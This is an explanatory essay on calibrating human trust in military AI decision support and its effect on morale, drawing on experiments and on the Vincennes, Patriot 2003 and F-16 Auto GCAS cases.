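# How Far Commanders and Troops Should Trust AI Advice, and What It Does to Morale

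## What it means to trust an AI recommendation the right amount

A military decision support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations to accept or reject. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, and the newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in imagery, summarise intelligence, rank possible targets and propose plans. A person normally makes the final decision, but how well this works as a safeguard depends on whether they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An officer who accepts every recommendation provides no check on the software, while rejecting them all makes it useless. People who used to search for targets or write plans also now spend more of their day checking the software's output, which may affect their commitment to the job and perhaps their willingness to fight.

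### What a commander gets, and who acts on it

The simplest AI output is a label, as when software marks a shape in an aerial photograph as a vehicle. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, counts this as data analysis and points out that users may not notice the AI because it sits inside a radio, a radar or a sensor. The most complex output is a course of action, a proposed plan that assigns tasks to particular units.

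What an AI system recommends depends on the user's job. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives some examples. An air defender gets a list of airborne objects that might be a threat and the units available to intercept them. A fires officer, who directs artillery and missiles, gets likely threats in order of priority and the units best able to engage them. A logistics planner gets a forecast of which units will run out of ammunition first, with options for resupplying them. A combatant commander, who runs American operations across a whole region, might get a notice of unusual enemy behaviour with suggestions for deterring it. The air defender may learn within minutes whether the software was right, but the combatant commander may never learn, because an enemy who does not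 attack might not have been planning to.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined strike. Intelligence analysts ask the system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians, then gives a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target on its list. A targeting analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius and comes with a new estimate of civilian harm. The targeting officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

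By the time the commander chooses, other people have already accepted the software's fused data, its ranking and its list of munitions. The commander still makes a real choice, but only among the options that the software and the staff have left. So the commander depends on the staff's judgement of the software as well as on the software itself, and may not see an error that an operator let through earlier.

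### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use the word "trust" for several different things. Strictly, trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make depending on the system reasonable, such as its accuracy under given conditions. Reliance is what the person does with a recommendation, whatever they say about trusting it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A radar operator with only one radar, for example, has to rely on it even if they have little trust in it.

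Some philosophers and computer scientists object to speaking of trust in a machine, because trust between people usually includes a belief in the other person's goodwill, and a machine has none. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, still use the word, but define it without goodwill, as positive expectations of the AI's performance. That definition seems good enough for an officer who wants to know whether a damage estimate will prove accurate. They also distinguish the trust of operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. Voters can distrust a system that its operators trust and use every day.

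A person's trust in an AI system is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand. The same degree of trust can therefore be too much for one system and too little for another. According to Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) in *Trusted Partners*, too little trust leaves capable systems unused and wastes time, while too much leads people to rely on systems that have limited abilities or haven't been tested enough. Mayer reports that operators tend to begin with very high expectations of machines, and that after seeing errors they often trust the system less than it deserves.

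### Four outcomes of advice

For a single recommendation with a correct answer, there are four possibilities.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (automation bias) | Appropriate rejection |

Automation bias means following wrong machine advice, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. The second kind of error does not fully fit the table because there is no advice to follow; the operator assumes that no alert means no problem. In a study Mayer describes, pilots with a computer aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft did better than pilots without it when its advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong.

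Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is right, or rejecting a machine known to do better than the alternative. An officer who switches off a system after one bad error and goes back to a manual method with a worse record shows the second kind.

To fill in the table, someone needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the system. It may be possible to establish this for a vehicle in a photograph, but often not for a plan.

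### A worked example: clear air and smoke

Suppose an AI classifies vehicles as hostile or not. It is right 95% of the time in clear conditions, which make up 70% of cases, and 60% of the time in smoke, which makes up the other 30%. An officer working alone is right 75% of the time in both conditions, and all errors are equally harmful.

| What the officer does | Clear (70% of cases) | Smoke (30% of cases) | Right overall |
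|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows the AI | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
| Follows it only in clear conditions | 95% | 75% | 89% |

Always following the AI gives 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845. Following it only in clear conditions gives 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.89.

An officer who knows only the two overall scores, 84.5% for the machine and 75% unaided, has a sound reason to follow the machine every time. Doing so loses 45 correct decisions in every thousand, all of them in smoke. No single level of trust suits both conditions, because any level that suits clear air is too high for smoke. Calibration therefore means knowing when to rely on a system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as trust that matches a system's capability under the conditions its users meet, and criticises studies that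 use only one global rating.

The overall score also depends on where the system is used. If the unit moves somewhere with more smoke, the system's accuracy falls even though the software is unchanged, and once more than about 57% of cases involve smoke, always following the AI is worse than ignoring it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use them. One such rule would be to use the system only in clear air. This depends on someone having tested the system in smoke and passed on the result, and on the officer being able to recognise the conditions that matter. That is easy with smoke, but might be harder with a change in how the enemy paints its vehicles.

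Even under the best of the three rules, the officer follows some wrong advice and rejects some right advice, which are the two bad cells of the table. Out of a thousand recommendations, the officer follows 35 wrong ones in clear air. In smoke, the officer decides alone. If the officer's errors are unrelated to the machine's, the officer contradicts the machine in 45 of the 180 smoke cases where it is right, and independently makes the same mistake as the machine in another 30. Since even a sensible rule leads to some rejection of right advice, a count of those rejections does not prove that the officer trusts the machine too little. In a log that records only the recommendation and the decision, the 30 shared mistakes would look like wrong advice followed, though the advice had no influence.

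This is why most experimenters make people answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis found that design in 20 of their 22 experiments. It allows two better measurements: how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it despite wrong advice. If the officer in the example did both perfectly, the pair would be right about 96% of the time. Judging each recommendation on its merits as well as the conditions could therefore raise accuracy from 89% to 96% at most.

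### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

An army can measure its people's trust in a system by asking them or by watching what they do, but the two measures agree only partly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, people who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so reported trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People with less trust were more likely to use the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

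One reason for the gap is that attitudes and actions have different causes. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI systems as prone to inventing facts, shallow in their reasoning and weak at mathematics, but still relied on them heavily. Their trust depended on how knowledgeable a source seemed, but social factors had more influence on which source they used, and those factors favored AI over human experts. The same could happen in a headquarters at night, when staff can use the software but the specialist is asleep.

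Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a gap between stated trust and behavior in a controlled experiment. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for one group, right half the time for another, and always wrong for the third. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the chatbot argued against each student's original answer. Students whose chatbot had been wrong all four times rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had just followed it, compared with the roughly 40% who might have changed their answer by chance.

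This is partly because the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and a person with no idea of the answer may take advice from a source they think poorly of. The three groups rated their chatbots 4.1, 3.9 and 2.5, and followed them on the last question 95%, 80% and 61% of the time. The ratings therefore put the chatbots in the right order, but they could not be used to predict how often people would follow a bad one.

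Learning that the chatbot was reliable did not help students in the always-right group notice when it was wrong. After it had given four correct answers, they followed it on the fifth question in 96% of the cases where it argued for a false one. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues used questions that people had answered correctly and with confidence, and had the chatbot argue for the wrong answer at the end. Among people who had received feedback throughout, 67% followed a chatbot with a good record and 21% followed one with a bad record. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages will not carry over to a command post, because the experiments used quiz questions and a chatbot told to persuade. The need for feedback probably will, and in combat feedback is often late or missing.

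*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies in risky settings, found that when people report less trust in an AI, their reliance on it does not consistently fall to match. A unit that complains about its software after a failure may still accept its recommendations nearly as often as before.

Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers largely don't measure them separately. The usual test for either is to vary how good the system is and count how often people follow its advice. By that measure, a staff officer who accepts a recommendation because there is no time to check it looks the same as one who has examined the system and found it sound. Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Ventura and colleagues showed 418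 people in the United Kingdom 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and asked separately about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The participants had trouble telling the three apart. Their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, during which they never saw the correct diagnosis.

Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration presupposes a knowable right answer. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly, the hiker takes that path, and it turns out to have no shelter from an approaching storm. In the four-outcome table, this is right advice followed, even though the hiker asked about the wrong thing. They accept that calibration works for well-defined problems. Classifying a vehicle is close to that, but choosing between courses of action is much more like the hiker's problem.

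In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople. Studies of military people are scarcer, so the experiments with cadets and officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, carry more weight than their size alone would give them.

### Morale

Morale is a looser idea than trust. In *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale*, Berntsen, Kischel and Husmann divide it into three parts, using a theory from the Swiss military psychologist Hubert Annen. Combat morale is the willingness to fight under extreme conditions. It depends on group cohesion, trust in leaders, clear objectives and, above all, mental resilience. Service morale is long-term commitment to daily military duty. It depends on clear tasks, meaningful work, recognition, decent leadership and career prospects. The third part, which Annen calls the morale to defend, is society's support for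 its armed forces and for the war they are fighting.

Service morale and combat morale are the two kinds that matter here. Society's support affects recruitment, and a scandal over an AI system could damage it, but it concerns the public more than the people who use the software. An analyst who approves machine-generated targets for a whole shift faces no unusual physical danger, but service morale depends on whether the work still feels meaningful. For soldiers who advance because a machine has marked the route as safe, combat morale is also at stake. A system that works may make them bolder, but Berntsen and colleagues conjecture that one that fails after soldiers have come to feel invincible could do more harm than never having had it. They drew on histories and second-hand reports, and they state that the data to measure how autonomous weapons affect morale do not yet exist. The evidence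 on decision support is also thin, and much of it comes from drone crews and intelligence analysts.

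## The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries: trusting too little and too much

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The computers involved followed fixed rules and were not AI in today's sense. But their crews, like the users of newer systems, had to decide how far to rely on what a machine showed them, and they had a few minutes at most to do it.

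### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once by radar and shows the crew the tracks alongside other sensor data. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

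The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | New track, transponder code 6760 in Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
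| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, Mode III only | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14; another tags the track "F-14" on a shared screen |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship reports an inbound F-14 to the task force commander; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand in reply |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
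| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, climbing | Shortly afterwards, an operator begins reporting a loss of height |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The ship fires; several of the crew later recall an altitude of about 7,800 feet |

The F-14 label began with a transponder reading. Aircraft carry equipment called identification friend or foe (IFF), which answers a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but Mode II is for military aircraft. When the ship's identification supervisor selected the Airbus on a console, this set the equipment to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The supervisor left it set there for almost 90 seconds as the Airbus flew away. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had matched another aircraft's reply to the Airbus. That reply was a Mode II code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. It could have come from a military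 aircraft on the ground, since the weather was carrying signals unusually far.

The tactical information coordinator, who kept track of the air picture, queried the Airbus again and got only a Mode III response, but still became convinced it was an F-14. The coordinator was later the main source of the reports that the plane was descending.

Those reports are harder to explain, because the coordinator's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have misread the console or called out distances that listeners took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect.

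Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. The large shared screens could show the F-14 tag but not live altitude. Each console had a text readout with the altitude, but Rogers normally left those to operators who were better trained to read them. He therefore depended on others, who told him that an F-14 was closing on the ship, ignoring warnings, gaining speed and losing height. According to General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, the air-warfare adviser who passed this on did not check the readout on his own console. The adviser said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them".

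The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because of its path relative to the Sides and partly because an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. Members of his crew recalled identifying it as a civil flight. The captain's decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading straight for his ship, but the same track clearly allowed a different interpretation.

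### What the inquiry settles

The Vincennes's Aegis system held data that fitted a civilian airliner, but it never identified the aircraft as one. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says Aegis did identify it correctly, and presents the crew's rejection of that output as harmful algorithm aversion. The inquiry does not support this account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The ship's radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code was correct, but Iranian military aircraft had used that mode too and had sometimes followed airline routes.

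The opposite interpretation, that the crew trusted a machine that had misidentified the aircraft, fits the record less well, because a crew member entered the F-14 label. It is still partly right, because the crew gave too much weight to one machine reading, the stray military code. The task force commander, who was on another ship, also approved the engagement partly because he trusted Aegis, although the identification he received was the crew's and he had no live data link to check it.

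Still, the crew mostly relied on each other. The adviser said afterwards that the data had meant nothing to him in the moment, because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. His account comes closest to the reading of Kahn and colleagues, though he was expressing confidence in his shipmates more than doubt about Aegis. The case fits awkwardly into the table of four outcomes because the crew neglected correct data, but Aegis gave them no recommendation to reject.

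It's less clear whether knowing the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that a captain using only the Aegis data might not have fired. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, headed for the ship and ignored warnings would have counted as hostile anyway. The tapes can't show which of them was right. All three were senior officers judging their own side, so their opinions deserve less weight than the recorded data. Crowe had initially repeated the crew's version in public, describing the plane as diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

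Crist issued the adviser a letter of censure for passing on the reports unchecked. Crowe opposed it, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. In Crowe's view, nobody can double-check every report during combat. If he is right, telling crews to be more careful will not help much, and changing the equipment is the better remedy. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and asked the Navy to look into making the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically. The first change would have shown the captain that the aircraft was climbing, and the second might have kept the crew from labeling it an F-14.

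### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces how the Army came to depend on the automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an older system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely.

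When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to handle each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this. A technical specialist on the Army's later inquiry told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

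The first shootdown came on the night of 22 March 2003. A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Tornado's descent met the software's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because they covered many types from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. The report also found that the aircraft's IFF had failed, most likely from a loss of power that gave the aircrew no warning.

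The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. The software already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile, so the query repeated part of its test and added no independent evidence. The simpler, unencrypted IFF codes that coalition aircraft also used could in principle have provided an independent check, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

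The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since its flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. The crew fired within their rules of engagement.

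After this, commanders wanted a second look before the system could fire, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. The F/A-18 shootdown happened under that arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley writes that the officer directing the batteries from battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

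The extra human step failed because the officer didn't know or remember what the machine would do next. He needed to understand the machine's modes as well as doubt the track. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The board thought Patriot's automatic operation and the trust crews had learned to place in its software suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

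Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000. Hawley counts eleven engagements, and two of them, or 18%, hit those same friendly aircraft. A commander planning flights might care about the first rate, but the second is closer to what an operator needs to know when a missile symbol appears. When real threats are rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms among harmless aircraft can make a large share of the alarms false.

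The true share may have been much larger, because the eleven include only the occasions when Patriot fired. The television station CBS-11 reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. It also reported that both lost jets appeared as ballistic missiles, which conflicts with the British finding on the Tornado, so its figure needs some caution. If it's even roughly right, a crew trained to trust every missile symbol had been taught to trust the system too much.

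Besides the crews' trust in Patriot, the Defense Science Board blamed weak links between air defence systems and the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. For Patriot itself, the board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

Hawley agrees that crews trusted the system naively, but he is less hopeful that more human oversight would help. He thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for long periods and then intervening at short notice. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require the crew to do.

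### What changed for Patriot crews

The immediate response was to rely on Patriot too little. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

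The Army also accepted that the system was not always right and added oversight of engagement decisions. Trainees began to practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system to confirm or refute its classification of a track. But the Army did not make training much longer, and its personnel practices still moved operators on before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new software, particularly when the tests departed from the script.

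Friendly fire has continued since then. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, mentions an F/A-18 that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down in December 2024 and three F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026. He does not say what part automation played, so these losses are not evidence for or against the Patriot changes.

### Why a reliable system gets less checking

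Checking takes effort, and checking a machine that is nearly always right seldom turns up an error. People therefore check less as the machine's good record grows, and they may miss the mistake when it finally makes one. Hawley describes this pattern in automated systems generally. The Patriot crews are a weaker example of it than they first seem, because their trust came largely from training and command pressure, and Hawley says the common belief that the system was reliable was inaccurate.

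Experiments provide better evidence. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but the finding only compares steady accuracy with changing accuracy. A consistently mediocre system could affect people differently.

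The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors go further in *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). As Pfaff summarises their argument in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), AI may be too fast and complex for people to control, watching a display dulls their attention, and skills decay without practice. People also tend to trust a generally reliable model even when they know it sometimes fails. Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, and that systems more prone to failure are typically safer because people give them more attention.

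The premises seem sound, but checking the conclusion takes some arithmetic. If a system makes N recommendations, a fraction e of them are wrong, and people catch a fraction c of the errors, then N × e × (1 − c) errors get through. Zerilli's argument is about c, but harm also depends on e. Here are some invented figures for two systems.

| System and checking | Errors per 1,000 recommendations | Share caught | Errors that get through |
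|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable system, lax checking | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Unreliable system, careful checking | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Unreliable system, very careful checking | 100 | 95% | 5 |

People using the unreliable system catch 80% of its errors, four times the share caught with the reliable system, but they still miss more than twice as many. To miss fewer, they would have to catch more than 92%. In general, if a system makes ten times as many errors, the share that people miss must fall to less than a tenth of what it was for fewer errors to get through. That could happen where errors are obvious and easy to check, but it is much less plausible for a crew with one minute and no independent source of information. So "typically safer" is too strong. Lyell and Coiera's finding doesn't support it, because people using a more reliable system can be more likely to miss each error and still miss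 fewer in total.

The calculation also leaves out the correct advice that people reject. A suspicious crew might spare a Tornado but then hesitate over a real missile. Making a system worse to keep its users alert would therefore add errors and also lead users to reject more good advice, which could do great harm in missile defence.

A better version of Zerilli's argument is about how people use a reliable system. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the vehicle ahead, though later work found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less simple than first thought. A headquarters might similarly respond to a good record by using its software more often or for more dangerous decisions. If the unit in the table used its reliable system for 3,000 decisions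 instead of 1,000, 24 errors would get through, more than with the unreliable system and careful checking. That would not prove the reliable system worse, because people would have made some mistakes in the extra 2,000 decisions without it. But a falling error rate does not by itself show that total harm is falling, especially if each error now does more damage.

The share of errors a crew catches also depends on the information it has, as well as its attention. Aboard the Vincennes, the consoles displayed the correct altitude, and one glance at the right moment could have exposed the false report. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the communications and codes that might have identified the aircraft as friendly, so a more suspicious crew could have done little except wait. Better displays and habits of checking would address the problem on the Vincennes, but the Patriot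 crew needed another source of information.

Crews can also practice catching errors without using a worse system in combat. Fogarty suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises should imitate airliners, using the proper codes and flying close to simulated attackers. Hawley similarly wants training built on tough cases, so that crews learn from experience when to trust the machine and when to look more closely. He warns, though, that it is hard to use simulators to prepare people for extreme situations, where a crew's intervention matters most.

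## Automatic collision avoidance in the F-16: trust earned through saves

The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system largely because the Army had trained them to. American F-16 pilots were wary at first of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes over a jet when it is about to hit the ground. After about three years of flying with it, nearly all trusted it. Auto GCAS is not strictly a decision support system, because it acts instead of advising. But pilots can switch it off, so leaving it on is a form of reliance.

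### Why the system waits until the last moment

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't respond. The pilot may be disoriented, fixated on a target, or unconscious from the g-forces of a hard turn. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), pilots who black out this way are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover. Controlled flight into terrain causes 75% of F-16 deaths, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system.

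Earlier equipment only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons why that was not enough: the warnings were prone to false alarms, a disoriented pilot could misread them or make the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot could not respond.

According to Niedober (2014), Auto GCAS uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, then compares its projected flight path with the profile of the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, the system makes a last-second recovery and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground.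 Beforehand, two arrowheads called chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display, and they meet as the system takes over.

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

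Suppose, hypothetically, that a version of the system that intervenes early could prevent 98% of these crashes, and a version that waits longer could prevent 90%. If pilots leave the second version on for every flight, the first prevents fewer crashes once they switch it off on more than about 8% of equally dangerous flights. If they switch it off on 25% of them, it prevents only 73.5% of crashes.

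To find out how long the system should wait before intervening, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They also rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the designers' term for the time between that limit and the last moment at which a maximum pull-up would clear the ground. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to danger because a jet flying level at 500 feet may have far more time to pull up than one in a steep dive at 2,000.

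### Three years of interviews with F-16 pilots

Engineers had been working on automatic ground collision avoidance since at least 1983, and it met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of US Air Force slides. Koltai and colleagues encountered the view that good pilots don't crash and so don't need the system. Several test pilots told them that Auto GCAS would be useful for their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves.

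Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots before the collision avoidance system reached ordinary squadrons, using questionnaires, interviews and observation at work and at social events. Lyons and colleagues, reporting on the same project, found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably, the chevrons showed when it was about to act, and it pulled up the way they would have done. They were more willing to trust new technology when a fellow pilot presented it instead of a manager or an engineer. Rumours reduced trust in the system. Some people had heard that it failed in a crash, but the aircraft involved did not have it installed.

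Eleven of the test pilots drew graphs of how their trust had changed. Most at first trusted the system less than they thought its capability deserved, and by the end their trust was only slightly below that level. This is encouraging, but the pilots estimated the capability themselves, so the graphs don't show that their trust matched what the system could really do. Koltai and colleagues also acknowledge that the pilots may have been too positive because they had worked on the system's development.

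*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the larger study, which involved surveys and interviews with about 500 operational F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust in Auto GCAS | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
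| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and found it confusing. It made many early errors, and some units flew with it switched off. At that stage, it mattered whether pilots could get the technical information to explain an error. A pilot who blames a faulty part can still trust the design, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that attributing faults to hardware problems was one of the factors that shaped first-year trust.

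An early save had also raised trust. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the first save, in which the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before the aircraft would have hit the ground. But Lyons puts the tipping point in the second year, when pilots saw a video of the system saving a student. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a head-up display recording of the fourth confirmed save, which is probably the same video. By the third year the video had become "kind of legendary".

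The activation figures suggest that pilots' trust did not depend on every intervention being a rescue. A third of the pilots in the last sample, between 26 and 35 people, had experienced an activation, but there had been only a handful of confirmed saves, so most of those activations must have been less clear-cut. Trust kept rising even though a new kind of unwanted activation became a growing concern in the second year. By the third year, pilots understood the problem and knew a fix was coming.

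It's hard to tell how much of the change was due to the saves. Over the same three years, the Air Force added the system to its pilot training, and pilots got used to a related function that let them trigger the recovery themselves. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had the training but never heard about the saves. The laboratory that ran the study had also helped to develop the system. Lyons reports what pilots thought of the system but gives no figures for how often they later switched it off, so the evidence for a change in behaviour is weaker than for a change in attitude.

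### The count, and the move to other aircraft

In the latest figure, from NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, says the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This count may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's older page *Auto GCAS* has the same numbers, and the US Air Force had already counted 12 F-16s saved in 2022, along with three F-22s. Adding the F-22s, which have one seat each, gives at least 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

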